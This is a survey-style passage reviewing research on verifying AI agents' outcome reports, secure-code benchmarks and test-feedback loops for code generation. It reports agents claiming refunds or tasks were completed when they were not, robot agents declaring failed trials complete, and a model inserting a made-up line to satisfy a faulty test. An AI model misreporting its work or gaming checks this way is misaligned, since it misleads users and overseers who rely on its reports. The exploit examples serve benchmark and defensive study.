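An agent that issues refunds or changes bookings ends its work with a report, which can be wrong even if every earlier message was polite and plausible. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 customer-service tasks that agents had failed. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent reported completing something it had not. In one case, an airline agent reported a $686 refund that was not in the database.

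The figure was only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence, starting from a problem that better reasoning cannot solve. If an agent sends a request and the server carries it out but the reply gets lost, the agent sees the same timeout it would see if the server had done nothing. The agent can tell the two cases apart only by checking the server's records.

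The experiment compared pairs of trials with the same model, task, starting state and planted fault. Only one trial in each pair let the agent check whether its action had had the intended effect. The tools sometimes reported success when the change had not happened, or failure when it had.

Across 144 pairs, checking reduced the rate of incorrect claims about the outcome by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.375), or 40 fewer incorrect claims. These include false reports of both failure and completion. In a set of 27 pairs where the tools had completed only part of a task but reported more, the improvement was 0.52.

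The average covers large differences between models. The reduction was 0.35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol could use the extra evidence, but it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid these errors without it. So the check may add nothing against this kind of mistake when the model is already cautious. Wang planted the faults, so the figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

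Correcting a report can prevent further damage, even though it does not finish the task. An agent that wrongly treats a payment as failed may send it again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that checks the current state before it repeats an action with an unclear outcome. In one simulated task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. Across two such tasks, the wrapper sharply reduced duplicate actions, while the task success rate stayed about the same.

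The check has to cover the claim that the agent makes at the end. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave robot agents a report whenever a grasp or placement failed. Success stayed at 73.3% over 60 trials. The agents declared 13 of 16 failed trials complete (81.2%), down from 14 of 16 (87.5%), a difference that could easily be chance.

When the system also retried failed actions automatically, the share fell further, to 75.0%. But more trials failed, so there were 15 false claims, one more than with no check. A robot can grasp and place every object successfully but still arrange them incorrectly, and a check on individual movements would miss that error.

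A check can also withhold answers without running code. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a model read the last few messages of a retail conversation and decide whether to accept the agent's work. The model could not look at the database or run anything, but it still rejected 83 of 137 failed tasks, along with 16 of 92 successful ones. The share of tasks in which the system accepted a failed result fell from 57.2% to 21.0%.

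A fall in accepted errors is not enough to show that running code or a tool helped. Model judges that read the answers are not dependable. In Advani's tests on similar tasks, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

The final decision also came too late to change what the agent had done. If the agent had cancelled the wrong order, rejecting its report did not restore the order. Withholding a report keeps its false statements from the user, but a check can prevent a harmful action only if it runs before the action takes effect.

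### How often answers are wrong and how wrong they are

Selective risk, as used so far, counts every wrong answer equally, however large the error. In the tests of public services, one misnamed filter made the wildlife database iNaturalist return 18,185 records instead of 11,212. Another made ChEMBL, a database of molecules with drug-like properties, return 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number.

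Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula can account for the size of an error, because *e* may be any measure of loss, such as an error in millimetres. Their guarantee, though, treats each answer as simply right or wrong, so it limits how often errors occur but not how large they are. The method uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold that will probably keep selective risk below a target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from a model's five best guesses no more than 2% of the time, while the system still answered for almost 60% of the images.

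*Risk Control Certifies Rates, Not Magnitudes* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the circumference of a fetus's head from ultrasound. An image model outlines the skull, then ordinary geometric software fits an ellipse to the outline and computes the ellipse's circumference. The system releases the measurement only if the outline covers enough of the ellipse and the circumference falls between a minimum and a maximum.

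The researchers used labelled images to choose how complete an outline had to be for its measurement to be released, so that at most 10% of released measurements would have a gross error (7 mm or more). The statistical test confirmed the limit. But on new images, the system reported a circumference of about 53 mm for a head that measured 324.6 mm, an error of 271.3 mm. The software had fitted a small ellipse to a bright arc at the edge of the skull, and the outline scored as nearly complete because the arc was smooth.

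The guarantee still held, because one gross error among about 150 answers adds less than one percentage point to the error rate, whether the error is 8 mm or 271 mm. When the researchers divided the images differently and repeated the procedure, the system passed the test again and then made an error of 233.3 mm on another image.

Raising the minimum circumference from 50 to 55 mm removed both failures. It cut the largest error to 11.4 mm in the first test and 11.1 mm in the second, and reduced coverage by at most 0.4 percentage points. Requiring a more complete outline could also exclude the bad measurements, but it reduced coverage by 19.0 points in the first test and 12.1 in the second.

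The researchers chose the new minimum after seeing the first failure, but they had fixed the candidate minimums before running the second test, so the second test is the better evidence. The rule works because a circumference of 53 mm is implausible for the heads this system measures. The rule could not catch a badly placed ellipse of a normal size.

The system also included a language model, which reviewed each measurement and could refuse to release it. Yang and colleagues tested whether this helped on 96 questions about head size and found essentially no difference. With a 50 mm minimum, the full system and the geometric software alone each gave 66 answers, with average errors of 1.76 mm and 1.78 mm respectively.

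When the researchers lowered the minimum to 25 mm, the software alone released one more answer, a circumference of 28.1 mm. That answer was wrong by about 267 mm and raised the average error to 5.74 mm.

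## How do benchmarks score safety and accuracy separately?

Selective risk requires only one grade per answer, right or wrong, while code is graded both on whether it works and on whether it is secure. In this section, an unsafe output means a program with a security flaw, except in the last part, which covers medical questions.

### Two sets of tests for the same program

Earlier evaluations often measured correctness on one set of tasks and security on another. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests both on the same program, and it uses whole applications instead of single functions. In each task, a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers users' requests. The 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks.

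One of the applications is a calculator that receives a sum as text and returns the result. A functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the result is 5. The easiest way to pass is to hand the text to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates any expression, including one that runs commands on the server. The benchmark therefore also runs *exploits*, or working attacks. One sends code instead of a sum, and another sends `10**10**10`, a number so large that computing it would tie up the server. Exploits for other applications include searching the database for unprotected passwords. A program counts as secure only if every exploit fails.

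Some flaws don't show in a program's output. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two programs that receive a hostile file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, so a test that only compares outputs can't tell them apart. But one tries to open the file and fails, while the other rejects the path without touching the disk. DualGauge records what each program does as it runs, and a language model judges from that record whether the attack worked. The model's verdicts agreed well with human labels overall (an F1 score of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower for two kinds of injection attack, though there were only five or six cases of each.

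### Four possible outcomes

With two sets of tests, each program has one of four outcomes. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, report the counts for all four. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that had contained each one, and asked coding agents to write it again from a description that never mentions security. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent rewrites a function, a file or a larger part of the project, so there are 450 tasks in total. These are the results for Claude Fable 5:

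| | Secure | Insecure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 113 | 297 | 410 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| All programs | 114 | 336 | 450 |

Four different rates come out of this table:

- functional success = 410/450 = 91.1%
- security success = 114/450 = 25.3%
- joint success = 113/450 = 25.1%
- security among correct programs = 113/410 = 27.6%

The 297 programs that work and are vulnerable are by far the largest group. A user who accepted every program that passed its functional tests would accept all 297.

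The functional and security rates alone don't determine joint success. If the functional rate is *F* and the security rate is *S*, joint success can be as low as the larger of 0 and *F* + *S* − 1, and as high as the smaller of *F* and *S*. For Claude Fable 5 that range is fairly narrow, from 16.4% to 25.3%. On DualGauge's Python tasks, GPT-5 had a functional rate of 38.6% and a security rate of 34.5%, so its joint success could have been anywhere from 0 to 34.5%. Patir and colleagues had to run both sets of tests on the same programs to find that it was 14.8%.

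Security success is a poor measure by itself because it counts programs that are secure but wrong. These made up 19.7% of GPT-5's programs, more than the 14.8% that were secure and right. In Dai and colleagues' extreme example, an empty function would pass every security test. Wu and colleagues therefore use joint success as their main measure.

They also tried to make sure that empty programs would fail. Their attacks reach a program by the same route as ordinary requests, and a security test that can't run counts as failed. To check this, they ran 762 candidate tasks with the missing code left out. The empty version failed both sets of tests in 754 of them. Most of the other eight involved a service that couldn't start without the missing code, so there was nothing to attack. The researchers dropped those tasks. This strictness is probably one reason only one of Claude Fable 5's programs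 was secure but incorrect.

These rates count a solution only if it passes every relevant test, so they are much lower than the share of individual tests passed. GPT-5 passed about 73% of the individual functional tests and about 73% of the security tests. The strict rule makes sense for security because an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

The rates also assume one attempt per task, which researchers write as pass@1. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them succeed. The chance that at least one of *k* programs drawn from these succeeds is

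pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 10 programs are both correct and secure, joint success is 20% with one attempt and 1 − 56/252, or 78%, with five. The higher figure is of use only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is the good one.

Papers can use the same label for different measures, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. "SecPass" is the security rate in the work of Wu and colleagues, but in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) it measures joint success on accuracy and security.

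### How often working programs are vulnerable

The last column of this table is the share of functionally correct programs that failed a security test.

| Source | System | Functional success | Joint success | Working programs that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vero and colleagues | OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| Vero and colleagues | OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
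| Patir and colleagues (Python) | GPT-5 | 38.6% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Patir and colleagues (Python) | GPT-5.4 with Codex | 46.7% | 24.3% | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they don't show a trend over time. Within BaxBench, the ranking changes when security is counted. Of the 11 models tested, o1 wrote the most working applications, but o3-mini wrote the most that were both working and secure.

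Zhao and colleagues studied *vibe coding*, in which a user describes a feature and accepts the agent's code with little review. They searched open-source Python projects for changes that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version just before each fix, deleted the feature that contained the vulnerability, and asked the agent to write it again. The project's existing tests checked whether the feature worked, and tests from the fix checked whether it was secure. They kept a task only if the old vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both. This left 186 tasks, in projects averaging 236,000 lines of code.

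In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version gave the right answer but returned immediately, and an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

In the best-performing setup, 79.3% of the working features had a similar kind of flaw, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security. Those models are now old, but Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer ones. The six agents they tested had functional success rates of 73.6% to 91.3% and joint success rates of 16.4% to 25.1%.

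A very small difference in code can make a program unsafe. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, six agents wrote a service that attaches disks by running the system's `mount` command. Four of them passed the command and its arguments as a list, so the system treated each argument as plain data. The other two, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, joined the command and arguments into one line of text for the shell to interpret. If a stored path contains a semicolon followed by another command, the shell runs that command too. Both versions passed all the functional tests.

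Agents avoided some flaws far more often than others. Joint success across the six agents was 34.3% on memory safety, where the defence is often a simple check that an index is within bounds, but only 0.7% on tasks about exposing private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers write bounds checks routinely, whereas keeping information private depends on a policy that the code doesn't contain. The description didn't contain it either, so these results show what agents do when security isn't mentioned. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised joint success by 16 to 22 points for three of the four agents tested.

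The low scores in DualGauge have a different cause. Its 307 tasks give only a description in words, with no existing code or function names. When Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures, 14 came from output in the wrong form, such as an unexpected wrapper around the result. So the finding that no model exceeded 15% joint success reflects vague instructions as well as poor security. That finding covers only models that write a program in one go. With GPT-5.4, the Codex agent reached 24.3% in Python, although two other agents did worse than GPT-5 alone.

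These figures don't measure how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured the more difficult of the public vulnerabilities they drew on. Ordinary code would probably have fewer places where it is easy to introduce a vulnerability.

### Newer models and remembered fixes

Endor Labs, a software security company, runs newer agents on Zhao and colleagues' tasks, leaving out a few whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports functional success of 82.1% and joint success of 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 67.6% and 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports 87.2% and 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

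These results are much better than Claude 4 Sonnet's, but 58% of GPT-6 Astra's working programs and 57% of Claude Fable 5.1's were still vulnerable. Because some tasks were omitted, comparing these results directly with the original 79.3% is slightly unfair to the older model.

Public vulnerabilities have public fixes, which may be in a model's training data. Endor Labs looks for signs that an agent copied a fix or reproduced it from training, and uses a language model to judge each suspicious case. Removing the confirmed cases lowered joint success from 46.4% to 32.4% for Claude Opus 5 and from 41.3% to 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed cases. The correction puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5, but it depends on a language model's judgement of where each fix came from.

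Scores also depend on the agent software used with the model. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, the same model had joint success of 29% with the Cursor agent and 19.0% with Claude Code.

### What a finite set of attacks misses

A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. If all the exploits are valid, the measured share of programs that are both correct and secure is therefore an upper limit on the true share.

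Vero and colleagues tested how far below that limit the true figure might be. They used Snyk Code, a commercial tool that looks for flaws in code without running it, to scan 237 working programs written by o1. Snyk flagged 25 programs that the exploits had not broken. On inspection, 16 of these were false alarms, and 2 concerned caps on how often users may send requests, which other software often handles. The remaining 7 had real flaws that the exploits had missed.

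Counting those 7 as insecure would lower o1's joint success by less than 2 points. But the test can only find flaws that Snyk detects, and Snyk failed to flag 64 programs that the exploits had broken. Flaws that both methods miss are still not counted.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to write new exploits for the same 28 applications, and these flagged more programs as insecure than the experts' exploits had. Bad tests don't seem to explain the increase, because a manual audit of all 71 new security tests found only one unsound test.

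The audit also found that some exploits can mark a reasonable program as insecure. Exploits that try to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious, in both the original benchmark and the new one, because the task didn't specify how much traffic the program should handle. Joint success is therefore not a strict upper limit.

Security tests can also be too easy to pass. Wu and colleagues examined an existing collection of vulnerability tests and found that many searched the source code for certain words instead of attacking the running program. An agent could pass some of them by adding a comment. The researchers wrote new tests and checked them by pasting the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments. They rejected any set of tests that the still-vulnerable code passed. Scoring software can also introduce errors. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* reports a case in which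 the software counted a program as secure although the only security test had failed.

Even sound security tests cover only a few of the possible flaws. Zhao and colleagues' tasks have an average of 3.5 security tests each, and each task's tests come from the fix for one known vulnerability. A program can pass them all and still contain another flaw, so "secure" in these results means only that the program resisted the few attacks tested.

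### Comparing models that solve different tasks

Researchers often report the share of a model's working programs that are secure. This rate is easy to understand, but it can rank models misleadingly because each model is graded only on the tasks it solved.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Model A solves only the easy tasks, 25 of them securely, so 50% of its working programs are secure. Model B gets the same results on the easy tasks and also solves all the hard ones, 10 of them securely. Model B does at least as well as Model A on every task and produces 35 secure, working programs to Model A's 25, but it looks less safe because only 35% of its working programs are secure.

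The same thing can happen when one model receives two different prompts. When Vero and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt that listed the vulnerabilities to avoid, the secure share of its working applications rose from 61% to 86%. But the share of applications that worked fell from 53.6% to 41.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose only from 32.9% to 35.4%. Most of the apparent gain came from insecure programs that stopped working and were therefore no longer counted.

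*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run on the 28 BaxBench applications in which 26 programs worked and 17 of those (65%) were secure. In another run, 19 worked and 16 of those (84%) were secure. The second run had a higher security rate but produced one fewer program that both worked and was secure. The runs used different frameworks and different ways of calling the model, so they don't show which approach is better.

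That study also counts programs whose security tests never finished, 5 in the first run and 10 in the second. Leaving them out of a security rate creates the same problem as leaving out programs that don't work, because the remaining programs may not be typical.

One remedy is to compare models only on tasks that all of them solved. Wu and colleagues did this for the 271 tasks on which all six agents wrote working code:

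| Model | Functional success | Joint success | Secure share of own working programs | Secure share on the 271 common tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

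Here the correction changes almost nothing, but the comparison is still informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has lower joint success than Qwen3.8-Max because fewer of its programs work, since the two are equally secure on the common tasks. Kimi-K3 has the opposite problem. It wrote the most working programs and the fewest secure ones. (Some of the researchers belong to the team that makes Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max wrote the tests, but it finished in the middle of the group.)

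In Zhao and colleagues' results, the ranking of two models depends on the measure. With the SWE-agent software, Claude 4 Sonnet had a joint success rate of 11.8%, compared with 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, averaged over three kinds of agent software.

Claude 4 Sonnet is the better choice for a user who wants as many good programs as possible. The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes safer code is weaker than the gap suggests, because the common set contains only tasks that every model solved. It can't be larger than the number the weakest model solved, and with one kind of agent software, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 24. The common set also leaves out the harder tasks that the weakest model failed, and it changes whenever researchers add a model to the comparison.

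### Grading wrong answers by the harm they could do

Some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are more dangerous than others, so a benchmark can score safety without a separate security test. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to 200 radiology questions. A radiologist labelled every answer option in advance, and a second radiologist did the same without seeing the first one's labels. A *high-risk error* is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. An *unsafe answer* is a narrower category, covering options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

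The researchers also measured *dangerous overconfidence*, which is when a model consistently gives a high-risk or unsafe answer to the same question asked many times. Such an answer counts if its consistency score is at least 0.80, where 1 means the model always picks the same option. The score is not the probability that the answer is right.

The study tested 34 models on the 200 questions under six conditions. The table shows averages across the models. Each figure is a share of all 200 questions, except in the last column, which shows the number of high-risk errors divided by the number of wrong answers.

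| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 44% |
| The same evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 40% |
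| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 41% |

The clinicians' evidence improved every measure, but they knew the correct answer when they wrote it, so the gains reflect ideal evidence rather than what a hospital could expect. Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

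When a multi-step search replaced a single search, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors rose by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3. Unsafe answers fell slightly, so the safety measures did not all worsen. Someone choosing a system by accuracy alone would pick the multi-step search and get slightly more high-risk errors.

Safety and accuracy diverged only modestly. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of wrong answers in every condition, so most of the large drop in high-risk errors with the clinicians' evidence came from having fewer wrong answers. A difference of 0.7 points on 200 questions is also little more than one question per model.

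Asking the same model repeatedly and taking its most common answer had almost no effect on accuracy or high-risk errors. Eight models answered each question up to 20 times. When they were given only the question, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Voting can correct a mistake only if the model usually gets the question right, and the models often repeated their high-risk errors. Across all 34 models, the average stability score was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Votes among three different models did no better on average than the best of the three alone.

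The study therefore measures the effects of evidence and sampling, not the effect of checking answers by running code or tools. The searches supplied text before the model answered, and nothing checked the finished answer. The study's scoring method would work for such a check if experts could label the possible answers in advance. Labeling is practical when each question has four or five options, but a free-text answer can contain a dangerous mistake that nobody has thought to label.

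## Does feeding test results back to a model make its code more secure?

The benchmarks in the last section ran security tests only to grade finished programs. A system can also run such tests during development, show the model the failures and prompt it to revise the code. In this section, a program counts as secure if it passes the benchmark's hidden security tests.

Systems that feed test results back to a model produce more programs that are both correct and secure. But most of them also give the model security advice and extra attempts, which can account for much of the improvement.

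### The loop, step by step

*SecGent*, the system in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, uses a typical loop. Suppose the task is to write a C function that puts a user's message into a log entry.

1. Before any code exists, the system searches the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, for weaknesses relevant to the task. One of the five it selects is log injection, in which an attacker puts a line break in a message to add a forged entry to the log.
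2. A model writes one functional test and one security test. The functional test logs "Hello, World!" and checks the format. The security test logs a message that contains a line break and a tab, and checks that neither remains in the entry.
3. The system freezes the tests, so the model can't later weaken one to make its program pass.
4. The model writes the program. It sees the task and the descriptions of the weaknesses, but not the tests.
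5. The system runs the program on both tests in an isolated container. The first version passes the functional test and fails the security test, so its score is (1, 0).
6. The model receives the failure message and proposes a revision that replaces line breaks and tabs with spaces.
7. The system runs the same tests on the revision. It accepts the revision only if at least one score rises and neither falls. The new score is (1, 1), so the loop stops.

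SecGent allows at most two revisions per program. The rule in step 7 rejects a revision that removes the flaw by refusing every message, because that would lower the functional score.

### Why functional tests are not enough

With only the functional test, the loop would have accepted the vulnerable first version and stopped. Allowing more revisions would not have helped, because the model would never have received a failure message. When the researchers simply gave the task to four open-weight models, 29.2% of the working programs failed the security tests.

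The same thing happened with Claude Code, an agent that can run its own programs. On 48 tasks, the researchers asked it to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. It wrote working code 94.2% of the time, but code that was both working and secure only 86.7% of the time. On six tasks, it failed to write secure code in any of five sessions. Asking for security as well raised the security rate from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the functional rate to 88.8%, so the share of code that was both working and secure rose only to 87.9%.

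The loop still needs the functional test to catch security measures that block valid input. In one task, a program had to allow redirects only to example.com and its subdomains. The first version correctly rejected example.com.attacker.com, but it also rejected the valid address music.example.com. The functional test caught the mistake, and the revised program accepted the valid address while still rejecting the attacker's.

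### How much the feedback added

The SecGent experiment used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four open-weight models (14 to 30 billion parameters) each wrote five programs per task. The loop had no access to the benchmark's own tests.

The researchers compared SecGent with four simpler methods. Direct prompting gives the model only the task. Simple retrieval adds weakness descriptions from a basic search, and CodeGuarder adds examples of vulnerable and corrected code. AutoGen has a second agent review the program for up to three rounds.

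| Method | Functional, open models | Security, open models | Joint, open models | Joint, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct prompting | 73.0% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 69.5% | 70.4% | 61.9% | 86.6% |
| CodeGuarder | 60.1% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 69.6% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% | 62.4% | 59.1% | 87.9% |
| SecGent without test feedback | about 77% | about 75% | about 70% | 89.4% |
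| SecGent | 79.6% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 92.1% |

SecGent raised joint success for the open models by about 20 points over direct prompting, but about 18 of those points came from the weakness descriptions and the instructions on how to use them, before the system ran any tests. Test feedback added about 2 points for the open models and 2.7 for Sonnet 5.5. Gemma 4 gained the most from feedback, at 4.8 points.

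The feedback also mostly repaired programs that didn't work. Across all five models, the system accepted 291 revisions, of which 71 achieved joint success and 11 lost it. In 66 of those 71, the original program had failed the functional tests. Only 10 revisions made a program secure without also making it work. One likely reason is that the models had already received security advice, so fewer working programs had flaws left to fix.

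Some of the losses came from bad tests. One test checked a program that lists a directory's contents, and wrongly expected the directory's own name in the list. The model added a made-up line containing the name, which satisfied the test but broke a correct program.

None of these comparisons gave both methods the same number of model calls. Direct prompting uses five calls to write five programs. SecGent can use 17 (two to write the tests, five to write the programs and ten to revise them), plus the calls that select the weaknesses. SecGent without feedback makes no revisions, so it also uses fewer calls than the full system. Some of the 2-point gain could therefore come from having another attempt.

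### Similar gains without running tests

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, achieved a gain of similar size without running any tests on the programs. In their system, language models act as planner, security advisor, code writer and reviewer. During generation, the system runs only a syntax checker, which confirms that the code is valid but doesn't test what it does, and the reviewer judges the program by reading it.

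MACGEN raised joint success on CWEval by an average of 19.6 points over direct prompting across six models. On the larger web applications in BaxBench, it raised joint success from 21.2% to 31.1% for GPT-4o and from 42.4% to 61.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With GPT-4o on CWEval, joint success was 50.4% with no planner, advisor or reviewer. Adding the advisor alone raised it to 66.4%, and the reviewer alone to 62.2%. All the parts together reached 70.6%. No version added or removed test execution, so the experiment can't measure its effect.

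MACGEN makes several calls where direct prompting makes one, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. But more computation doesn't guarantee a better result. INDICT, an older system in which two critics discuss the code, used about six times as many tokens as MACGEN on 25 Python tasks, yet with GPT-4o its joint success on the full benchmark was only 56.3%.

### Seeing the tests or receiving the failures

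Tests can also help as instructions, even if nobody runs them. For example, a test that sends a line break to a logging function shows the model that line breaks matter. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* separates this effect from the effect of feedback. The study used 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks, with four Qwen models and one DeepSeek model. The hidden tests covered different behaviours and kinds of attack from the visible ones.

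In one comparison, each model wrote a program in a single call, with or without the visible tests in its prompt, and the system ran no tests before the program was final. Showing the tests raised joint success by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of benchmark and model. For Qwen3-32B on CWEval, joint success rose from 22.2% to 73.3%. But it fell in two of the nine combinations, in one case from 89.1% to 81.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

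On the CWEval tasks, showing only the functional tests helped all three models, but less than showing the security tests too.

To measure the effect of feedback, the researchers took 465 programs that models had written without seeing the tests, and ran the visible tests on them. Of these, 252 failed at least one test, and the model could revise each one up to twice. When the model received the full error logs, 83 programs went from failure to joint success and 3 went the other way. The net gain of 17 percentage points was close to the gain from showing the model the tests in advance.

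Here the feedback did remove security flaws. In 45 cases, the revision fixed a flaw in a working program without breaking it. This is a much larger share than in the SecGent experiment, probably because these models had received no security advice and the researchers had supplied the tests in advance.

The format of the feedback made almost no difference. Shorter reports that put security failures first led to 80 repairs and no losses. Each format did better on 6 programs, and they tied on the other 453.

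Feedback added less when the model had already seen the tests. In that case, only 47 of 330 programs failed a visible test, and revision brought 18 of the 330 to joint success.

The study is small, and none of its comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Feedback also used about 0.8 extra calls per program, and the study did not give the original model the same number of extra calls without failure messages. That control matters because in İşcan's experiment with very small models, fresh attempts solved as many problems as attempts that used test results.

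### Where the tests get their expectations

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied what a test-writing model needs to know. They measured correctness rather than security, on small Python functions whose short descriptions left out some of the rules. For example, `clamp` keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. Its full specification requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, but its short description doesn't mention this.

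One model wrote each function from a short description. Another wrote tests, and a repair step used the failures to correct the function. In the main comparison, the test writer received either the full specification as a list of rules or only the short description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Both versions used three model calls and the same number of tests.

Of the 48 functions in the main experiment, 30 were wrong before repair.

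| Tests | Wrong functions caught | Functions correct after repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | n/a | 38% |
| From the description | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Twice as many from the description | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| From the description, told to cover edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| From the full specification | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The content of the specification mattered far more than its format. A test writer that received it as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of the 30 errors, while one that planned its own list of cases without the specification caught 2.

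Tests written from the specification also produced fewer false alarms. On three trickier tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written with them.

So running tests does little good if they don't check the right behaviour. But the main experiment doesn't show that running them was necessary. The model that wrote the functions never received the full specification and could learn the missing rules only from failed tests. It might have done just as well if the researchers had given it the rules at the start. The benefit also depends on the model lacking some of the rules. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid programs, so the tests had no errors to find.

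### Judging what the program did

A security test written by a model may use the wrong attack or expect the wrong result. FALCON, the system in Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, avoids the second problem by having the model write only the attack. FALCON runs the attack and records what the program does. To test file access, for instance, the attack can place a file with a unique marker outside the folder that the program may read. If the marker appears in the program's output, the program has read a forbidden file. FALCON checks for signs like this with twenty-one hand-written rules, and a model judges the cases that the rules can't settle.

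The researchers compared four kinds of feedback on CWEval, giving GPT-5.4-mini up to five rounds with each. The middle column shows the change in the share of programs rated secure by the feedback method itself.

| Source of feedback | Change in programs it judged secure | Change in hidden joint success |
|---|---:|---:|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL, which analyses code without running it | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
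| A model that reads the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

This is better evidence for execution than SecGent's results, because every method had the same limit on rounds. A model that read the code approved more and more programs, but joint success on the hidden tests didn't improve. Model-written tests did no better, even though the system ran them. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that faulty self-written tests can make programs worse.

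However, the number of calls wasn't equal. FALCON usually tries 5 to 10 attacks on each function, while a loop stops early if its feedback reports no fault. FALCON also had the hand-written rules, so the full 25.2 points can't be credited to execution alone.

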